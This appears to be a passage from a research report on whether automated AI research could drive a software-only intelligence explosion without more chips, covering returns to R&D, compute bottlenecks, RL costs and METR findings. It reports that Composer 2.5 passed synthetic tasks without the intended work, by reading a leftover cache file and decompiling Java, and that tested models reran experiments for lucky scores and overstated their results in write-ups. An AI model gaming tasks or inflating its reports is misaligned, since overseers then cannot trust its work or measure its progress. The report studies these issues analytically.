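Composer 2.5 looks at first like the opposite case, in which the gains came from better tasks and methods. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one method for making them, an agent takes a working program with many tests and removes a feature while keeping the rest running. The new task is to write the feature again, and the original tests check the result. This produces many tasks from existing code without anyone writing them by hand.

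The number of tasks overstates the improvement in data if some tasks are flawed. Composer 2.5 found ways to complete tasks without doing the intended work. In one case, it recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such cases. Larger sets of synthetic tasks need more of this checking, which also takes compute.

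Training compute also changed. Cursor lists "scaling training" among the causes of the improvement, and reports that 85% of all the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training and RL, with the rest going into the base model. Both versions started from the same base checkpoint, but Cursor pretrained it further on code before RL began, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the company hasn't disclosed the data. The two models may therefore have differed even at the start of RL. The comparison shows that a company can get a much better model from the same open-source base, but not how much better Composer 2.5 would have been with Composer 2's compute.

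More figures from Cursor might not settle the question, because tasks and compute can each make the other more useful. Cursor needed new tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the old ones, and extra training on those would have taught it little. New tasks without enough compute to train on them would also have been partly wasted. Suppose the scores had been as follows (the numbers are invented):

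| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 50% | 53% |
| New compute | 51% | 60% |

The total gain is 10 points. Adding compute first attributes 1 point to compute and 9 to tasks, while adding tasks first attributes 3 to tasks and 7 to compute. Both divisions are valid, but only the 3-point gain from new tasks alone measures the improvement at fixed compute. Cursor would have to train a model on the new tasks with the old amount of compute to find it.

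*RLVE* came close to running this experiment. It restarted a small model's progress by training it in new environments, and used less compute than further training on the old problems did. But that model had little left to learn from the old problems, and a model that still has plenty to learn from its existing tasks would probably gain less from new environments.

Other companies also change several things at once. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it used many more environments, better data and a more stable training algorithm, and that the model kept improving as training went on. The model also learned to reason more and take more turns on difficult problems, sometimes to excess, so its inference compute probably rose as well.

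Cursor is relying on scale as well as tasks and methods for its next step. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

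## When more research effort can make up for fixed compute

A company that can't buy more chips may still be able to do more research. If AI systems do the research, each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which can look for the next improvement. A software-only explosion requires this gain to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements and the need for compute to test ideas.

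### The returns to software research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe innovation:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency $A$, $E$ is research effort, and $\theta$ is a constant. The larger $\beta$ is, the faster the difficulty of finding improvements rises as software gets better. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps when many researchers work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work.

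Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run, so $E$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. The returns to software research are the ratio

$$r = \lambda/\beta,$$

so the threshold for an explosion is $r = 1$. Put another way, $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

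Forethought's report on automated AI research illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. There is one researcher at first, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings take:

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if r ≈ 0.6 | Months | Papers needed if r ≈ 1.7 | Months |
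|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

With the lower value of $r$, each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last but has only twice as many researchers, so it takes 1.5 times as long. With the higher value, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The total time then approaches 8 months as the number of doublings increases, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite at 8 months. Physical limits would stop a real explosion, but nobody knows how far those limits are above the efficiency of the first automated researchers.

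If $r$ is below 1, progress can still be fast for a while. In another Forethought example, $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Efficiency then rises about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress becomes much slower.

### What past research suggests about r

To estimate $r$, researchers compare past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test each proposed change, so Epoch AI used the number of tests as a measure of effort and converted the gains in playing strength into equivalent computing time. This gave an estimate of 0.83 for $r$, with a standard error of 0.15. In computer vision and three other fields, the median estimates were all above 1, but each relied on a single average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers. Epoch AI gives the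 chess result more weight. For comparison, estimates for the US economy as a whole are about 0.25 to 0.32.

Forethought used similar evidence to estimate a range of roughly 1 to 4 for AI software, including an allowance for new capabilities and post-training. It lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and would lose the easy discoveries that become available whenever computing reaches a new scale.

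Tadepalli bases an estimate of $r$ on efficiency in running models, not training them. This efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates gives an $r$ of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In this model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The central estimate for that condition is 3.45, well above its own threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people still did most of the research.

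Many estimates for language models also assume that training efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. At Epoch AI's current best guess of 10-fold, $r$ would be about twice as high, since ln 10 is about twice ln 3. But the same Epoch AI essay argues that such estimates credit researchers with gains that came partly from larger training runs, which would make the true $r$ lower. After weighing both corrections, the essay considers an explosion less likely.

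### Adding compute for experiments

The simple model treats research as purely intellectual work. To include experiments, economists replace $E$ with a production function that combines two inputs:

$$F = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $K$ is research compute and $L$ is research labour, whether human or artificial. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and $\rho$ sets how easily one can replace the other.

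Measure both inputs so that today's amounts equal 1, which makes $F$ equal 1 as well. Now hold $K$ at 1 and let $L$ grow without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, and $F$ approaches

$$\alpha^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this limit is $2^{2.5} \approx 5.7$ for $\rho = -0.4$, and $2^5 = 32$ for $\rho = -0.2$. If the pace of progress is proportional to $F$, these are the largest possible speed-ups at today's level of software, however many researchers there are and however clever they are. The formula gives the following speed-ups for smaller increases in labour:

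| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The choice of $\rho$ matters little for the first tenfold increase in labour and a great deal after that.

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI used that study to argue that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. According to Forethought's essay on bottlenecks, other economic estimates of $\rho$ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between 2 and 100.

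A speed-up limit of 5.7 would rule out an explosion under some definitions. Forethought's threshold is a 100,000-fold gain within a year. If software normally improves 3-fold a year, reaching that threshold takes an average speed-up of about 10.5, which is above the limit. If it normally improves 10-fold a year, an average speed-up of 5 is enough, but progress would have to stay close to the limit all year.

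It probably wouldn't stay there, because improvements keep getting harder to find after research input has stopped growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what sustained acceleration requires when compute is fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

| Value of ρ | Compute and labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
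| Above 0 | Labour can replace compute | r > 1 |
| 0 | An intermediate case | (1 − α)r > 1 |
| Below 0 | Each needs the other | Improvements get easier to find over time |

They consider the last condition implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

### How much compute contributes

In the intermediate case, the production function becomes $F = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$. More labour always helps, but it helps less when compute is fixed, so an explosion requires $r$ to exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$ instead of 1. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on labour's exponent, $1-\alpha$.

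*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets this exponent at 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in US data. An intelligence explosion would then require $r$ above 1.4. But those data cover research in all fields, few of which use as much computing as AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that research output is proportional to compute^0.4 × labour^0.6. The compute exponent is 0.4 because Greenblatt thinks that AI researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted, and $10^{0.4} \approx 2.5$. The estimate relies on intuition and informal polling, not on an experiment.

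Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used OpenAI's spending instead. In 2024 the company spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute made up 59% of the total. Compute's share rises to about 75% if the salaries cover only research staff and the total also includes their equity and a broader range of research costs. Ho and Whitfill took the middle of this range, about 67%, which leaves a third for labour.

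Either exponent can be combined with past growth rates to estimate $r$:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{\alpha g_K + (1-\alpha)g_L},$$

where $g_A$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of software efficiency, research compute and labour, in logarithms. This assumes that all three have grown steadily.

| | Greenblatt's figures | Ho and Whitfill's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, growth a year | 3.5 times | 3 times |
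| Research compute, growth a year | 4 times | 3.7 times |
| Research labour, growth a year | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Exponent on compute, α | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| r | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| (1 − α)r, which must exceed 1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Greenblatt's first calculation was more favourable to an explosion, but Greenblatt then accepted a correction to the method, which leads to the 0.90. If software improves 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the result is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold. With Ho and Whitfill's figures, the result would be only about 0.66, well short of the threshold, even if software improved 10-fold a year.

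Most of the gap between the two results comes from the exponent on compute. Greenblatt's growth rates would give 0.38 with an exponent of 0.67 instead of 0.4. Ho and Whitfill's method has the advantage of using real budgets, but a budget share equals the exponent only if a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the market price. Good AI researchers are scarce, and if OpenAI wants to hire more than it can find, labour contributes more to research than its share of spending suggests.

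Both calculations also treat a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of research labour. Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that a doubling of efficiency is worth about two doublings of labour, because more efficient training also makes models more capable. That would double the result from Greenblatt's figures to 1.8, well above the threshold, and the result from Ho and Whitfill's to 0.64, still below it.

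The exponent also matters if there is a hard limit. At $\rho = -0.2$, the greatest possible speed-up is about 98-fold with $\alpha = 0.4$ but 7.4-fold with $\alpha = 0.67$. A forecaster who knew $\rho$ exactly would still be uncertain about the limit by a factor of more than ten.

### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, one per company per year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they could see how companies responded. Their equation is

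$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{c} + \text{constant},$$

where $w$ is the wage, $c$ is the price of compute, and $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. A value above 1 means that the two are good substitutes, and a value below 1 means that $\rho$ is negative.

The first estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, or a $\rho$ of about 0.6. As compute became cheaper, companies had bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, which happens when one input readily replaces another. With this estimate, the speed-up from labour would have no hard limit, and an explosion would only require $r$ above 1.

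The second estimate measured experiments relative to the size of the company's largest models. If a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier training run, the relevant input is research compute divided by training compute. Such experiments became more expensive over the decade, because training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, but companies did little to replace them with labour. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

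We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. With a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply a limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that limit would be a speed-up of about 330. They also point out that adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate so much if the first version were correct.

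The two estimates show that whether labour can make up for fixed compute depends heavily on how large experiments must be to be useful. It may be able to if researchers can learn what they need from small training runs, but it probably can't if they have to test every idea near frontier scale.

### Replies to the bottleneck objection

In a Forethought essay on bottlenecks, Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect $\rho$ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that economists measured $\rho$ where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have most of. Automated researchers might reorganise their work in days, though doing so may require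 experiments. A sceptic can reply that poor evidence justifies uncertainty about $\rho$ rather than a higher value, and that Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which is based on AI companies, is lower than the manufacturing one.

Davidson also argues that the economic estimates describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. That is slightly above the limit of 5.7, so the guess and the limit can't both be right. Still, eight guesses about a situation nobody has observed are weak evidence against the limit. Better researchers would help most if they learned more from each experiment, because the same chips would limit how many additional ideas they could test.

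A more fundamental reply is that research needs experiments, not compute as such, and better software makes experiments cheaper. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Suppose software efficiency $A$ multiplies both inputs. The production function then gives

$$F(AK, AL) = A\,F(K, L),$$

so research input grows in proportion to $A$ whatever the value of $\rho$, and the condition for an explosion is again $r > 1$. The bottleneck disappears without anyone adding a chip.

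However, useful experiments get larger as models improve. If the best model takes ten times as much effective compute to train, and useful experiments must grow in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency allows no additional experiments. In intermediate cases, the number of useful experiments grows as $A^s$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. If $\rho$ is also negative, experiments become the limiting input and an explosion requires $sr > 1$. With $s = 0.5$, $r$ would have to exceed 2.

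Davidson responds that software progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments as training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. A company could also stop making its models larger for a time and work on reaching the same capability with less compute. Forethought's earlier report adds that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

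But the total supply of compute grew throughout that decade, so history doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Predicting how a known method will perform at larger scale is also easier than discovering which new method will work there. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. In the ScaleRL experiments, the batch size that did best in a short run did worse in a long one. Small experiments are clearly useful, so $s$ is probably above zero, but there is little evidence that it is close to 1.

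Davidson next argues that a low limit on the speed-up is implausible. At $\rho = -0.4$, trillions of the most intelligent researchers imaginable could speed up today's progress by less than six times, even though they could catch every bug before an experiment began, stop unpromising runs early, choose far better experiments and optimise every part of the software. Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This conclusion rests mainly on intuition and conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

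Past growth in compute and labour gives Davidson some support here. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by perhaps three or four. If each were nearly useless without more of the other, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra compute would hardly help, yet companies keep buying more compute. The objection is weaker against the version based on frontier-sized experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed much less than the amount of compute.

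Davidson's last main reply is that AI research has many routes to progress, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might improve prompts, the tools around a model or its training data, none of which necessarily requires large experiments. This is a good reason not to apply a single value of $\rho$ to the whole field. But a route that avoids the bottleneck has to remain productive for a long time to sustain an explosion. Better prompts and tools can produce only limited gains from a given base model, and researchers still have to check whether new training data help.

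Davidson's replies make a strong case that progress could speed up considerably before compute became a hard limit. At $\rho = -0.2$, a thousand times as much labour would make progress ten times faster. The replies make a weaker case that the acceleration would continue. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10% to 40%, and Epoch AI's more sceptical essay puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15%. These forecasts overlap, although Davidson calls the objection unconvincing and the Epoch AI author expects strong bottlenecks.

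Smaller accelerations are easier to defend. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from compute and software together. If effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year (3-fold from software and 4-fold from chips), a 100,000-fold gain amounts to about 4.6 years.

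### If the stock of chips keeps growing

Companies will almost certainly keep buying chips, so Forethought's report on automated AI research concludes that an intelligence explosion is even more likely than its analysis of fixed hardware suggests. But growth in hardware doesn't imply that a software-only explosion is more likely.

Since effective compute is the product of software efficiency and the stock of chips, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

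$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{software}} + g_{\text{chips}}.$$

In an explosion, the growth rate keeps rising. If the stock of chips doubles every year, $g_{\text{chips}}$ is constant, so the total growth rate can keep rising only if software progress keeps accelerating. Steady growth in chips makes AI progress faster but can't turn it into an explosion. If software progress is already accelerating without limit, an explosion doesn't require the extra chips.

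More chips do prevent progress from fading out. In the simple model without experiments, if $r$ is 0.7 and the number of chips doubles every year, software efficiency settles at

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.3$$

doublings a year, about a 5-fold improvement. With a fixed stock of chips, the same value of $r$ would bring ever slower progress. A hard limit on research speed would also rise as companies bought more compute for experiments.

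Chips could contribute to an explosion only if their own growth kept accelerating, for example because AI systems greatly sped up chip design and factory construction. That feedback loop would be different from the software one and probably much slower.

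## What costly reinforcement learning changes in that case

If the stock of chips stopped growing, a company that wanted more reinforcement learning (RL) would have to take the compute from its other work, which would slow progress. But RL consists largely of running a model, so it also benefits from improvements that do little for pretraining.

### How the cost slows progress

The most direct effect is on final training runs. Once a company uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, increasing RL compute tenfold makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. On the same chips, a three-month run would then take more than 16 months. The company's researchers would probably find a better training recipe before the run finished.

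Testing ideas about RL also takes a lot of compute. OpenRSI, an early-stage project to measure how well AI agents can improve real training recipes, puts one run of its main post-training task at 20,864 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A company running experiments on 50,000 of these chips all year could do about 21,000 runs of that size. That would be plenty for human researchers, but if automated researchers had a million ideas a year, the company could test only 2% of them this way. Smaller runs take less compute but can make good ideas, such as the larger batch size in ScaleRL, look bad.

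Automated researchers would also compete with RL for chips, because doing research and producing rollouts both involve generating text. The company would have to choose between running the AI researchers it has and training better ones. If a research assignment is about as long as a rollout, then by Redwood Research's estimate, training on one hard programming task uses as much generation as 100 to 1,000 assignments, plus the compute needed to update the model.

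The growth of RL has probably also inflated estimates of past software progress. If RL had the same effect as 100 times more pretraining compute by November 2025, as Ord's figures imply, and total training compute at most doubled, an estimate based only on that total would attribute at least a 50-fold gain to software. Much of that gain came from the one-time growth in RL's share of training compute, so a forecast that extends this rate into a period of fixed compute will be too high.

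### Cheaper rollouts on a fixed budget

Suppose a company has 100 units of chip time a year, and its engineers find a way to generate the same amount of text with a quarter of the chip time. A saving of that size is realistic, since it would take about 15 months at the roughly threefold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to software.

| Use | Chip time before | Chip time for the same work afterwards |
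|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and its experiments | 30 | 30 |
| RL rollouts | 30 | 7.5 |
| RL updates | 10 | 10 |
| AI researchers | 15 | 3.75 |
| Customers | 15 | 3.75 |
| **Total** | 100 | 55 |

The same amount of RL that used to take 40 units of chip time now takes 17.5. If the company still gives RL 40 units, it can do 2.3 times as much. The increase is less than fourfold because each update takes as much chip time as before. If the company also gives RL the chip time saved on AI researchers and customers, RL has 62.5 units, enough for 3.6 times the original amount.

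A second fourfold saving would add much less. Updates would by then take more than half of RL's chip time, so the company could do only 1.6 times as much RL as after the first saving. Even if generating text took no compute, RL could not exceed seven times its original amount, because the updates alone would then fill all 70 units outside pretraining. To go further, the company would have to reduce the compute that updates take or get more learning from each rollout.

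RL may also be a poor use for the 45 units freed by the first saving. By Ord's exchange rates, 3.6 times as much RL is worth only about 1.5 times as much pretraining, whereas putting all 45 units into pretraining would provide 2.5 times as much. The company could also run 13 times as many AI researchers, although they might then lack compute for their experiments. So a company can benefit a good deal from generation that takes less compute, even if RL scales badly.

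### How much compute a company could move

A company can also take compute from research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final runs of released models with their total spending on research and development compute. The last two columns below show what these figures imply for reallocation.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs | Increase in final runs if all the rest moves | Increase if a quarter of the rest moves |
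|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 times | 3.4 times |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 times | 2.8 times |

A company with OpenAI's 2024 budget would have 5.7 times as much compute for RL if it moved a quarter of the compute it uses outside the final run into RL. This assumes RL already makes up half of the final run.

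These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on the estimated cost of one video model, and would fall to about 12% without that family of models. OpenAI's comes from a year when RL was still small, so it may be different now. The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic, and chips usually do less arithmetic per hour in experiments than in final runs. That difference matters little here, because the company would be moving chip time. But the extra chip time would produce less arithmetic in RL than in pretraining. Denain and Wu assume that RL uses at most about 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with up to 35% for pretraining.

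The main drawback is that the rest of the budget goes to research, including experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. A company that moved all of it would get one much larger model and then have no compute left to find the next improvement. Moving a quarter might be worthwhile, but it would bring only one jump, and a software-only explosion needs each improvement to lead to another.

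Other ways of getting more from RL use less of the research budget. Khatri et al. and Tan et al. found that small runs can sometimes predict the results of large ones, reducing the need for full-scale experiments. AI systems can also build RL environments, and in experiments by He et al., adding environments improved agents more than adding rollouts did. Building environments is mostly programming, so a large automated workforce could do much of it without waiting for long training runs. This approach makes better use of plentiful labour than the other ways of compensating for RL's high compute use, though someone still has to check that training on the new environments helps.

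### Two readings of scale dependence

If many software improvements pay off mainly in large training runs, progress on a fixed stock of chips seems likely to be slow. Forecasters who started from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 21,400-fold gain, instead of the 155-fold gain at fixed compute, would have to lower their forecasts.

Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Each level of compute may make a new set of improvements worth finding, and some sets may be much richer than others. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what remains. In Forethought's example, an explosion that began once training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might draw on many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷, and those methods might also be easy to find. Even a clumsy early Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM in a large enough run, so researchers would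 need less skill to notice the improvement.

Both readings can be right, since one is about the average pace of progress at a fixed scale and the other is about how much is left to find when compute stops growing. There could be a lot left to find in RL, because developers began very large RL runs only in 2025 and have had little time to look for the methods that work best at that scale. A freeze would let them catch up, and progress might be fast for a while.

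But a company with fixed chips would never reach the next set, and would gradually use up the one it had. Measurements also support the pessimistic reading, although they come from small models. The optimistic reading relies on methods that nobody has found yet. Scale dependence is therefore a better reason to expect an acceleration to fade than never to start.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gave evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis,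 and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

The doubling was more than some well-informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

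Even if growth in compute did not speed up, compute still increased. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Steady growth in compute can't explain why progress sped up, but it still contributes to the faster pace.

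Suppose that effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, 3-fold from software and 4-fold from training compute, and that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. For capability to rise twice as fast, effective compute must grow 12 × 12 = 144-fold a year. If training compute still grows 4-fold, software must contribute 36-fold. If training compute then stopped growing, capability would rise at 1.4 times the old pace instead of twice, assuming that researchers could keep finding improvements as quickly without more compute for experiments.

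They would probably find that difficult. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. If overall progress has doubled, software progress must be about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research labour must have grown by the square of that, about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because improvements get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. By Cotra's estimate, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of progress, even at a company whose compute is growing.

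Experiment compute may also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them proportionally more compute. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of what it did. If extra chips were hard to get, the company would have added fewer, and AI's share would be larger.

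This affects how strong the assessment is as evidence about bottlenecks. Tom Davidson of Forethought holds that Anthropic's research labour has sped up while its compute growth has not. If so, a doubling of progress would count against the view that scarce experiments make extra labour nearly useless. If Tadepalli is right, growth in experiment compute sped up too, and the doubling is much weaker evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Compute bottlenecks could still appear later, and progress could depend on methods that need larger training runs.

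METR foresaw no bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. To work out how much of the faster progress came from additional RL, outsiders would also need the figures METR saw for RL and for training compute in each area. A company that keeps buying chips may never hit a bottleneck that would stop a company with a fixed supply.

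### Longer tasks and the limits of checkable work

METR published more general evidence two weeks later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a 10-fold increase a year. Publicly available models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

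An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, also estimated the rate at about 10-fold a year, up from 3-fold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Either the boost from RL has lasted longer than the forecast assumed, or something else has replaced it, such as better base models or AI-assisted research.

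The trend in task length can't show what would have happened without more chips, because compute was growing throughout. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They derive a model in which task length grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so progress slows when compute does. The model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it isn't evidence against one. The historical record fits this model, but it would also fit one in which software could have kept improving without more compute.

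The trend also comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, which suit RL best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools, though the data are too limited to rule one out. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

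AI research needs this kind of judgement, and teaching it with RL may take a lot of compute. To score a model's choice of experiment, a developer may have to run the experiment. If each experiment uses as much compute as the OpenRSI run, eight attempts at a single training problem would need about 167,000 GPU-hours, more than the longest ScaleRL run. A developer could use smaller experiments or train another model to predict the results, but the scores would be less reliable. Models could therefore keep improving quickly on checkable tasks while improving more slowly at choosing good research directions.

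### Tests with a fixed amount of compute

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) limited Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a post-training method better than a strong existing one. They compared the results with the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, which neither model had seen. That method gets more learning from each rollout, so a discovery like it would matter on a fixed stock of chips.

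Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after comparing scores at similar training times and excluding gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get lucky scores, and their write-ups overstated how original and useful the methods were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in their training data did better, but still fell short of the original result.

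This test covers one discovery, and 3,000 GPU-hours is less than Khatri and colleagues used to test a single design choice. The test compared the models' work with a finished paper, not with the work of people given the same budget. The models also worked alone, whereas at Anthropic people direct them. AI could speed up a human team considerably without being able to replace it.

A second test, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, had a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure a rate of progress, but they suggest that the agents' weakness is research judgement rather than programming.

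The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to measuring software progress on fixed chips. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible on the same eight chips, so faster times come from better software. One improvement, an optimiser called Muon, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that AI systems helped with four recent improvements.

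METR has tested how well AI agents do on the same problem by themselves. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR looked for the level of spending at which agents become more expensive than people. For individual models this was a few thousand dollars at most, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest so far. METR concluded that agents working alone had barely contributed to progress, but it hadn't tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or anything newer, and models have improved quickly since.

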